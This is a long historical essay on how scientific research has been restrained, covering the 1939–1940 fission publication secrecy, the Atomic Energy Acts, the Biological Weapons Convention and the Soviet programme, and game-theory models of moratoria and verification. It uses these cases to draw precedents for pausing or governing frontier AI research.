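# Past restraints on scientific research and their lessons for governing AI research

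## What it means to restrain a field of research

Restraining research means postponing, limiting or abandoning a line of scientific inquiry, or withholding its results, because the experiments or results might cause harm. Scientists have sometimes agreed to restrain themselves, and at other times funders, legislatures or groups of states have imposed restraints on them. The best-known cases involve nuclear fission, biological weapons, combining DNA from different organisms and altering human embryos. Proposals to pause or slow work on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have led people to look to these cases for precedents.

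Much of the research is dual-use, meaning that its results can be used for good or harm. An experiment that shows which mutations help a virus spread could help someone develop a vaccine or start an epidemic, and the scientist who publishes it cannot control who reads it. Restraining such work therefore usually means losing some of its benefits.

### Kinds of restraint

People use the words for these restraints loosely, so it helps to ask of each one whom it binds, what happens to a violator, and how it ends. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, similarly describe moratoria by their scope, by who adopts them and whom they bind, and by the conditions that end them. They note that the penalty tends to depend on who imposes the restraint. Scientists who bind only themselves can often enforce the promise only by persuasion, while an outside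 authority may control funding or have legal power.

| Restraint | Whom it binds | What a violator faces | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium: a pause that its makers mean to end once they have an answer or a rule | Those who join it, or those under the authority that orders it | Anything from colleagues' disapproval to legal penalties | On a date, an event or a decision |
| Ban: a prohibition with no planned end | Everyone under the body that issues it | Prosecution, if the ban is a statute | Only by repeal |
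| Guidelines: written rules that are not law | Those who accept them | Lost standing; lost grants if a funder insists on them | The issuing body revises them |
| Funding condition | Those who take that funder's money | Lost grants | The funder changes its terms |
| Prior review: an outside body examines the experiment or paper first | Those who must submit their work | Refusal, or sanctions for evading review | Case by case, as the reviewers approve |
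| Publication restraint: the work goes on but the results stay private | Authors and editors who agree, or those under a secrecy law | Lost standing, or prosecution | Someone publishes, or the reason for silence lapses |
| Licence: permission that the law requires | Everyone in the country who wants to do the work | Loss of the licence, or prosecution | The legislature changes the law |
| Treaty | The states that join, which must then bind their own scientists | Pressure or sanctions from other states | Expiry, amendment or withdrawal |

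One restraint can fit several rows at once because the terms describe different features. "Moratorium" and "ban" describe how long a restraint should last, "funding condition" and "treaty" describe where its force comes from, and "publication restraint" describes the stage of research it applies to. In October 2014, for example, the US government imposed a moratorium through a funding condition when it stopped paying for certain experiments on viruses until it understood the risks better. In Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, the law professor Hank Greely distinguished that top-down decision from pauses that scientists impose on themselves, such as the one before the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA at Asilomar in California.

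The word "moratorium" first meant a debtor's permission to pay late. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper that a US presidential bioethics commission ordered in 1997, Cook-Deegan accepted the wider sense of a suspension of activity pending further analysis or some other action. But he observed that the word sometimes means "a ban I don't want to call a ban". His example is the US Congress's refusal to fund research on human embryos and fetuses. The refusal looked temporary because it was part of spending and authorization laws that expire, but its supporters meant it to be permanent. They also knew that private clinics would continue the same research.

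Within a few years of the birth of Dolly the sheep, the debate over human cloning had produced several of these forms of restraint. *Support of Voluntary Moratorium*, a letter from the biotechnology industry's trade association, BIO, backed a pause until the bioethics commission had reviewed the matter. The Society for Developmental Biology instead set a five-year term, in a declaration that appears in the Society for the Study of Reproduction's *Human Cloning* (1997). Russo's *US council* reported that a later presidential council distinguished between a ban and a moratorium. All 17 members wanted a ban on cloning to produce children, and 10 of them also wanted a four-year moratorium on cloning for biomedical research. A fixed end date is easy to check, but the pause may end before the question behind it is settled.

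Prior review can also become a ban without anyone voting for one. US regulations forbade federal funding of research on in vitro fertilization unless an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed it. The board stopped work in 1980, after its budget went to another commission, so no project could be approved. As Cook-Deegan recounts, the research moved to private centres funded by patients' fees and donations, where the federal funding condition did not apply. In 1988 Congress's technology assessment office concluded that the government had thereby lost its most direct means of influencing the field.

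The forms also differ in how easy they are to correct. By the mid-1990s the US committee on recombinant DNA had said that it would not "at present" consider proposals to make inheritable changes to human DNA. Germany had made such changes a crime, and Britain had a licensing authority that could not approve them. In 1995 researchers proposed moving the nucleus of a woman's egg into a donor's egg, so that her children would not inherit a disease she carried in her mitochondria (small structures in the cell that have genes of their own). Few of the people who wrote the rules had imagined this. Cook-Deegan pointed out that the US committee could allow it by announcing a new policy, that the British authority might be able to allow it, depending on how its statute was read, and that the German parliament would have to change the law. He thought this a strong argument for the American wording.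 It is, although a committee with that freedom could also loosen a rule just because researchers are impatient.

### Why restraint is hard even when everyone wants it

Suppose two laboratories could each run the same risky experiment. The table shows what one laboratory gets from each combination of choices, counting prestige, money and its share of any harm. The numbers are the same for the other.

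| | The other holds back | The other proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| This laboratory holds back | 3 | 0 |
| This laboratory proceeds | 4 | 1 |

If the other laboratory holds back, a laboratory gets a payoff of 4 by proceeding and 3 by holding back. If the other proceeds, it gets 1 by proceeding and 0 by holding back. Proceeding is the best reply to either choice, so both laboratories proceed and each gets 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by holding back. Promising to hold back does not help, because a laboratory that fully believes its rival's promise still gets more by proceeding.

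Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone, and the only one in this game is for both players to proceed.

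Laboratories do feel this pressure. Early in 1977, a group at the University of California, San Francisco was racing a Harvard group and others to copy the insulin gene. It used a carrier molecule that the US committee had provisionally approved but that the head of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan treats the breach as inadvertent. The group destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified but technically inferior carrier. He also notes that the laboratories worked around the clock, while the committee overseeing them met four times a year.

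If a penalty or lost reputation cuts a laboratory's gain from proceeding alone from 4 to 2, and the other payoffs stay the same, mutual restraint becomes stable. When the other laboratory holds back, holding back brings 3 and proceeding only 2. When the other proceeds, proceeding is still better, by 1 to 0. The game now has two equilibria, mutual restraint and both proceeding, and which one the laboratories reach depends on what each expects of the other. The Stanford entry calls this game a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only together, and notes that others call it a game of assurance or trust.

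The example also shows how much trust a laboratory needs before holding back is the better choice. If *p* is the chance that the other laboratory holds back, holding back is worth 3*p* on average, and proceeding is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is more than one half. A harsher penalty for proceeding alone would reduce the trust needed. If proceeding alone brought only 1, holding back would be better when *p* was more than one third. But if the penalty still left a laboratory that proceeded alone with more than 3, proceeding would remain the better choice whatever the other laboratory did.

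The effect of a penalty depends on who bears it. Loss of reputation hurts a laboratory that proceeds while the others hold back, but it hardly hurts anyone once they have all proceeded, so the payoff when all proceed stayed at 1. A law that took 2 from every laboratory that proceeded would also lower that payoff to −1. Each laboratory would then do better by holding back whatever the others did, so the laboratories would have to trust that the law would be enforced but would not have to trust each other.

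Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, suffered both kinds of penalty. In July 1980 he put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad, in breach of US rules. He resigned as chairman of his department, lost several grants, and for three years had to attach the report of the investigation to certain applications. Cook-Deegan thought the main punishment was the damage to Cline's reputation, but the prospect of it had not stopped him. The constraints Cook-Deegan studied generally worked well, though isolated individuals could still violate them. That may be tolerable when one violation harms two patients, but it would be much less so when one could start an epidemic.

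Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) apply the same reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. The five factors they think favour cooperation correspond to parts of the example: high trust (a high *p*), a larger shared reward (the 3), a smaller loss for whoever waits alone (the 0), a smaller gain for whoever runs alone (the 4) and a worse result when everyone runs (the 1). They also note that this reasoning assumes being first is worth a good deal, whereas in many markets latecomers do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. In those markets, a company gives up less by holding back than the table suggests.

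### What verification adds

Verification is how parties to a restraint check that the others are keeping it. For example, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers AI agreements in which inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. These checks can make each side more confident that the other is holding back. They also make a secret run less attractive, because the other side may find out and respond.

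Under the original payoffs, a laboratory that runs alone gets 4. If the other laboratory's only response to discovering a breach is to start up too, each gets 1. A secret run with a chance *q* of being discovered in time is then worth 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint once *q* exceeds one third. Gan's model of two rival countries has the same structure but different payoffs, and its threshold is about 32 percent.

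A one-in-three chance of detection is a surprisingly low bar, but it is enough to deter cheating only under certain conditions. The cheating must be discovered while a response can still help. In Gan's example, the weaker country would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader at the start of an agreement but only 8.6 months a year later, because computing power keeps growing during the pause. An inspection system that takes ten months to notice cheating would therefore be fast enough at first but too slow a year later. Each side must also gain at least as much from cooperating as it loses to the checks. A country that cheats anyway, against its own interest, still gets away with it about 68 percent of the time, so deterrence falls well short of prevention. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, not as estimates.

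People disagree about which of the two games describes competition in AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous for everyone in it that even a side racing alone would do worse than under mutual restraint, as in the version with 2. On that view, people who demand near-perfect verification have the wrong game in mind. Gan's result makes this dispute somewhat less important, because it requires only modest detection even with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs. But in Gan's model, both sides racing remains an equilibrium however good the inspectors are. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes a similar point from Allan Krass, a writer on nuclear arms control, that verification can only assist parties who already recognize that the race is futile and have the will to act on it.

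### Which cases can serve as precedents

A past restraint is useful for thinking about AI research if it bore on the research itself, rather than only on the sale or use of a finished product, and if a record survives of how it ended or changed. Eight cases outside AI that meet these conditions are:

- the physicists' silence about nuclear fission from 1939
- the treaty against biological weapons
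- the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments and the rules that followed
- the US government's attempts to control research on codes
- the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory
- the bar on editing DNA that children would inherit
- the pauses in gain-of-function research, which gives viruses or other organisms new or stronger properties
- the effort since 2024 to prevent mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules

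The biological weapons treaty fits loosely, because its text forbids states to develop and stockpile the weapons and does not mention research.

The selection of these cases favours public disputes, and probably American ones. Herzog and Parson, who compared twelve moratoria, included only those that had taken effect, had prompted significant US or international debate, and had already been adequately covered by other scholars. They also found that no earlier study had drawn on more than two cases. Matthijs Maas, who surveyed abandoned technologies for Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), argues that restraint looks rarer than it was because people remember the failures of arms control and overlook the weapons that nobody built.

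Undetected violations can also make a restraint look more successful than it was. Cook-Deegan counted two breaches of the recombinant DNA guidelines, but described them as the ones "we know about". The San Francisco group did not mention its breach when it announced the insulin gene in May 1977, while Congress was debating laws on this research. Few recorded violations may mean good compliance or poor detection, and the record alone is often not enough to tell which. Greely thought a couple of examples were too few to conclude whether the Asilomar process works. Eight assorted cases do not support a success rate either, but they can show in some detail what sustained or weakened a given restraint.

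## Nuclear fission: from scientists' silence to government secrecy

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that a neutron, an uncharged particle from inside an atom, could split a uranium nucleus in two. Physicists soon called this fission. Each fission released energy and seemed likely to release more neutrons. If, on average, more than one neutron from each fission split another nucleus, the reaction would grow by itself. If two did, the number of fissions would double at every step, and after 80 doublings a single step would split about as many nuclei as half a kilogram of uranium contains. Whether anyone could build a reactor or a bomb therefore depended partly on how many neutrons each fission released, which nobody had measured at the start of 1939.

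Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about a nuclear chain reaction since 1933. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Szilard patented his early ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science. They also thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

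Szilard was in New York when he heard about fission, and he took the idea to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" In reminiscences published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when pressed, put it at 10 percent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 percent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

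### Why Paris published

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group was one of the few that could do the decisive experiment. The surviving letters between them show that this first approach was tentative. Szilard explained that fission might lead to bombs and that some physicists in America were discussing whether to stop publishing on the subject. He did not yet ask Joliot-Curie to withhold anything, but promised to cable if the Americans reached a decision. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, about another matter. Weart points out that Fermi's letter showed the French they had a competitor but did not mention secrecy.

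No cable came, so the French went ahead, and on 18 March *Nature* printed their finding that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and Fermi, working in separate teams at Columbia, had just found the same thing and sent papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American journal. Szilard and his fellow refugee Edward Teller wanted to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to go along with the majority, and the journal delayed publication. When Fermi learned of the French paper, he saw no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He argued that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot-Curie would have to agree to withhold his results too, because otherwise the Americans could read his work without sharing theirs.

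At the end of March, Szilard and the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a definite plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, but the journals would delay printing them until it was clear that publication would do no harm. Meanwhile, the authors would share their manuscripts with cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. This plan was better designed than a bare promise to keep quiet, because the journal's record would protect an author's claim to a discovery, so authors would lose less by waiting, and the cooperating laboratories would gain access to each other's unpublished work.

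The scientists' attempt to keep fission research secret came close to succeeding. Two prominent British physicists promised support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that the research could be kept secret, but he drafted instructions to his institute in Copenhagen. A group working on fission in Washington also agreed to withhold its future papers.

The French answered on 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work in February. This was a misunderstanding, since that group had seen only delayed neutrons, which emerge seconds after a fission and are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this and asked again. Joliot-Curie replied, "Question studied my opinion is to publish now."

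Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, attributed the French refusal to a single American letter that reached the *Physical Review* before all the Americans joined the pact. Weart found several other reasons in the participants' recollections. The French thought a bomb was many years away but nuclear power was much closer, and they needed to be first with their discoveries to attract money for it. Joliot-Curie also disliked secrecy on principle. The French found it hard to believe that everyone would keep such an unprecedented pact when, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting it. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have been more persuasive.

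In a letter of 19 April, Joliot-Curie told Szilard that he accepted an agreement in principle, but that it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to work on the question. No version of Szilard's plan could have met that condition, because the plan was meant to keep results from laboratories in Germany.

American restraint ended soon after the French refusal. George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, hesitated over whether to keep delaying the papers, then decided to publish them. According to Szilard, one reason was that Rabi had concluded that the results were already widely known after finding a physicist in Illinois who knew them. But Szilard himself had told that physicist, under a pledge of secrecy.

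On 22 April *Nature* printed a second French paper, which put the number of neutrons per fission between three and four. The true value is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was, and it convinced many physicists that one was possible. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that by the end of the month the ministry was banning uranium exports and had held a secret meeting on military uses of fission. In Britain, the French paper led George Thomson to warn his government.

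Weart judges that Szilard's effort "failed disastrously". It is hard to say how much delay complete silence would have caused. Szilard and his collaborator Walter Zinn needed only an afternoon to see the neutrons once they had the equipment, and German physicists could have built the same equipment. But the experiment needed a strong radioactive source and an interest in chain reactions, and in early 1939 only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing it. Silence could have hidden the evidence that a far more destructive bomb might work, but the prospect of such a bomb was already common knowledge in 1939, according to Badash, Hodes and Tiddens in *Nuclear Fission* (1986).

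### Breit's committee

When war broke out in September 1939, physicists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States, which was still neutral, continued. A letter from Albert Einstein that Szilard had helped write led President Roosevelt to set up a committee on uranium, which Szilard hoped would also deal with secrecy. He pointed out that physicists without a reputation give up a good deal by not publishing, and suggested paying them some compensation. The committee did nothing about it. At its meeting in April 1940, an admiral proposed that the scientists censor themselves.

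In February, Szilard had already asked the editor of the *Physical Review* to delay his own paper on how a reactor of uranium and graphite might work. But Szilard, the leading advocate of secrecy, also used the paper to press the government to speed up uranium research. He and Einstein let officials know that it would be published unless the government asked him to hold it back and took some action on the research.

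Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who had discussed the matter with Szilard, organized a voluntary system for withholding papers on fission. He became chairman of a subcommittee on uranium publications at the National Research Council, part of the US National Academy of Sciences. In June 1940 he began writing to journal editors on his own initiative, asking them to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee circulated the papers by mail, released the harmless ones, and let only a limited number of researchers see the rest. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks the committee controlled publication on fission throughout the United States. The government took no part, and there was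 no legal penalty for refusing. American cryptographers tried a similar voluntary review about forty years later.

The most important American papers of this period fared as follows.

| Work | What it showed | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard, February 1940 | A reactor of uranium and graphite would probably work | Szilard asked the journal to delay it |
| Herbert Anderson's doctoral thesis, April 1940 | How uranium absorbs neutrons | Anderson held it back at Szilard's urging |
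| Anderson and Fermi, spring 1940 | Graphite absorbs very few neutrons | Fermi kept it secret at Pegram's request |
| Louis Turner, May 1940 | A reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would undergo fission | Turner asked the journal to delay it |
| Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, June 1940 | Neutrons can turn uranium into a new element, neptunium | The *Physical Review* printed it |
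| Glenn Seaborg's group, after December 1940 | The discovery of plutonium | The details stayed unpublished until after the war |

Szilard's persuasion and Pegram's request had kept four of these papers out of print before Breit's system was running, but this informal approach missed the neptunium paper. Nearly all natural uranium is uranium-238, which is useless as the explosive in a fission bomb. Turner had worked out that uranium-238 should change, in a series of steps, into an element that fissions easily after it absorbs a neutron. This element, now called plutonium, was the explosive in the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945. McMillan and Abelson, at Berkeley, had observed the first part of this process. They published because they were studying new elements and did not see the connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, and the episode helped win support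 for Breit's committee. A rule that relied on authors to recognize a dangerous result would not have stopped this paper, but an outside reader who knew of Turner's work might have.

Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because the war had changed people's minds. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told him that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier. The request also came from a committee of the National Academy instead of a few refugees. And rivals in France, Britain and Germany had stopped publishing too, so an American who held back a paper in June 1940 was much less likely to lose credit to a foreign group with the same result. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, eventually kept Breit's promise. According to APS News (2024), he sent the withheld papers to be published in March 1946, and warned the president of the American Physical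 Society that some people might criticize their publication.

### What the silence changed abroad

The strongest evidence that withholding slowed a rival concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they cause more fissions but absorbs almost none of them. Ordinary water absorbs too many. The practical candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen and is very hard to produce in quantity.

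In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that graphite absorbs very few neutrons. When Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram persuaded him to withhold it. German physicists made their own measurements later that year and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Weart argues that publishing the American figure could have led them to a different approach and might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

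The argument is plausible, because the published figure would have directly contradicted the German one. But the Germans made the mistake themselves and had some chance to correct it. In 1941 Wilhelm Hanle, another physicist in the German project, pointed out that traces of boron and cadmium could spoil such measurements. Historians have since concluded that army officials knew purer graphite might work but thought it too expensive. The silence probably helped to keep the Germans on heavy water, but it is unlikely to have been the only reason. Even a working graphite reactor would not have given them a bomb without a large industrial effort to produce plutonium. The silence also affected Germany's enemies in Britain, who long shared the view of French refugees that carbon was an unlikely choice.

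In another respect, the silence may have backfired. According to a well-known story, Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals in early 1942 for responses to a discovery that he and Konstantin Petrzhak had announced in the *Physical Review* in 1940. He found none, and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Outsiders could certainly see the change. TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced voluntary censorship of all American scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had so little new and nonsecret research to print that it now appeared once a month instead of twice.

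Issues in Science and Technology gives a broader version, in which Igor Kurchatov, later the head of the Soviet bomb project, and his colleagues took the drop in fission papers as confirmation and pressed Moscow harder. But Kurchatov had told his government about the military possibilities of fission in 1939, while American journals were still printing papers on it, and Soviet spies had reported on the British bomb project by the end of 1941. The missing papers may have strengthened the physicists' case, but Moscow had earlier and better evidence. Their absence revealed American interest in fission but still kept details such as the graphite figure secret.

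### From silence to law

None of this restrained the research itself. Szilard recalled that nobody in the United States was running a chain-reaction experiment with natural uranium from June 1939 until the spring of 1940, but that was because of a lack of money and urgency. The research grew as publication stopped. The government provided $6,000 for graphite and other needs in the spring of 1940 and gave Columbia a $40,000 contract that autumn. In 1942 it brought the work together in the Manhattan Project, which started the first reactor that December and tested a bomb in July 1945. The physicists had wanted to keep their results from Germany, and many of them were working hard to build the weapon first.

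The Manhattan Project replaced voluntary restraint with military control. Officials checked researchers' backgrounds, limited what each of them could know and kept the production of fissionable material at remote sites. After the atomic bombing of Japan, the government released Smyth's account of the project. Von Hippel explains that the account was meant to show scientists and journalists what they could discuss and what was still secret. Officials had decided that they could not keep the basic science secret, so the report covered it but gave much less information about how to build a bomb.

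Outsiders could still work out secret information for themselves. Nine physicists from the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the bomb, used the report as the starting point for a book on fission and submitted the manuscript in 1946. According to the Princeton Alumni Weekly, security concerns delayed the book until 1948, and officials persuaded the physicists to drop their discussion of implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium until it explodes. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes the manuscript as a statement about the futility of scientific secrecy.

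By then Congress had passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It created a legal category called "restricted data", which covered information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. Restricted data was secret from the moment anyone produced it, without an official having to classify it, and stayed secret until the new Atomic Energy Commission released it. People came to call it "born secret". The Act also gave the government a monopoly over fissionable material, which prevented companies from developing nuclear power on their own.

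This restraint was far stronger than Breit's, but it did not preserve the American monopoly for long. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, with help from wartime espionage. Issues in Science and Technology argues that the system cut off legitimate research, damaged relations with Britain and gave officials a way to silence critics. It also suggests that excessive secrecy may have accelerated the arms race, though that is harder to establish.

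According to CERN Courier, Szilard, James Franck and other project scientists in Chicago tried to warn policy makers that the ideas behind the bomb could not stay secret, and that many countries could build one if they had the material. On that view, lasting restraint required international control of the material.

The United States proposed something like this in June 1946, when its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. Countries would hand the technology over to an international body, which would control uranium and other raw materials and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and refused to give up its own veto over punishments for violators. Negotiations had stalled by the end of the year.

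*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of work that applies nuclear history to AI, reports two explanations for the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe emphasize the emerging Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasize that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The explanations are compatible, and the order of the steps gave the Soviet Union good reason for suspicion. It would have had to accept inspection and give up its own project while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have had to disarm before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The United Nations had no means of protecting whichever government held back first.

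With no international agreement, the domestic law remained in force, and Congress loosened it in 1954. The new Atomic Energy Act aimed to encourage a nuclear power industry. It let private companies build and run reactors under licence and made it easier to share some information with allies. The Act kept the category of restricted data and the rule that information could be born secret.

The best-known challenge to that rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist with no access to secret documents, had worked out the principles of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons factories. *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print his article, but in March the government obtained a court order forbidding publication. The judge, Robert Warren, reasoned much as Szilard had with Fermi, by asking which mistake would be worse. Wrongly stopping the article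 would limit free speech, while wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war.

The order lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that described much of the same design. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. The case ended before the appeals court ruled, so it left open whether the government can lawfully treat information as secret when a private citizen has worked it out without access to any secrets.

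## Biological weapons: a treaty ban without inspection

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced all methods of biological warfare, ordered the destruction of existing US stocks and limited the programme to defensive research, such as work on immunization. The United States asked for nothing in return and did not insist on international controls, which it had made a condition of giving up its nuclear weapons. In February 1970 the White House extended the decision to toxins, which are poisons that living organisms produce.

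The programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of work, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes both superpowers as having advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s.

But many of Nixon's advisers doubted that the weapons were worth having. Germs take days to make people ill, depend on the weather and may spread to the attacker's own side, so commanders could not rely on them in battle. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that if anyone used germs against the United States, he would respond with nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, still wanted to be able to retaliate with biological weapons, but Defense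 Secretary Melvin Laird and the president's scientific advisers favoured ending the offensive programme.

There were political reasons too. Critics at home and abroad were attacking the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Biological weapons might also give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale, and the United States, which already had nuclear weapons, gained nothing by drawing attention to a cheaper alternative.

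On this reasoning, the United States was better off holding back whatever the Soviet Union did. It was therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma and did not need inspectors before it acted. The Soviet Union turned out to value the weapons more highly than the United States did.

### What the treaty forbids

Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone in July 1969. Until March 1971, the Soviet Union wanted one that also covered chemical weapons. The United States sided with Britain. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological … Weapons*, which prints the treaty with a history of the negotiations, explains that armies had used chemical weapons in modern wars and many states kept them as a deterrent. Those states would be reluctant to give them up without reliable assurance that others had done the same.

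Governments therefore agreed on a biological weapons treaty quickly, partly because they cared less about keeping these weapons. The chemical weapons treaty took until 1993, but it created a permanent body of inspectors. Some governments noticed at once that the biological treaty lacked inspectors. France abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the text by 110 votes to 0, in part because it thought the international controls were inadequate. China called the treaty a "sham" and criticized it for leaving out chemical weapons.

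The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to make, store or obtain germs or toxins if the kind or the amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also promise not to make weapons or delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Members had nine months to destroy any of these they already had. The ban has no end date, though a member can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

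The treaty therefore allows a laboratory to keep a deadly germ to make a vaccine, test a protective mask or study a disease. It also obliges members to help each other with peaceful biology. Civilian experiments that make a germ more dangerous can also be lawful if their purpose is peaceful, and governments have had to deal with such experiments separately.

The drafters had little choice but to define the ban by purpose, because a ban on the germs themselves would have stopped the medical research that protects people from them. But an outsider cannot see purpose, because vaccine makers and weapons makers grow the same organisms in much the same equipment, and people building a defence also have a reason to study attacks. Quantity is a better clue, since no vaccine programme needs tons of a pathogen, but an outsider has to get into the building to measure it.

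The convention gives no one the right to inspect sites in a member's territory. Each government must enforce the ban on its own territory. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, accusing the United States and Ukraine of running military biological programmes in Ukraine. The Council voted down Russia's proposed investigation.

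### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official copies. In the years just after signing it, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly under a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites.

Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director, later recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and thought the Americans had only hidden their programme better. The official story did look odd from Moscow, because the United States had given up a working weapon in the middle of an arms race and demanded nothing in return. Alibek's own government had signed the treaty and continued its weapons programme, which must have made it easier to suspect the Americans of doing the same.

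American secrecy gave Soviet officials further grounds for suspicion. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept a small store of toxins in defiance of Nixon's order. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat, has argued that American intelligence also used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret biological programme. It is hard to know how much the suspicion mattered, because a government that wanted the weapons anyway would have found it convenient. But even Soviet officials who wanted to know whether the Americans had stopped had no way to check.

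The Americans did not know what the Soviet Union was doing either, until an accident gave them a clue. In April and May 1979, anthrax, a disease that mainly affects livestock, killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million east of the Ural Mountains. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American analysts re-examined satellite images after press reports appeared. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and concluded that the site had released anthrax into the air.

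Several scientists doubted the American case. The CIA consulted Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, and he questioned the second-hand reports behind the case. An American professor who lived in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Washington was also accusing Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that proved unsubstantiated. In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet doctors to present their account in the United States, and the next year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

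Meselson changed his mind after the Soviet Union collapsed and he could investigate in person. He led a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and again in 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team worked from interviews, gravestones, pathologists' notes and a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, removed three people from the list because their preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man, for a total of 66 deaths. They also documented 11 survivors. Other accounts still give at least 68 deaths.

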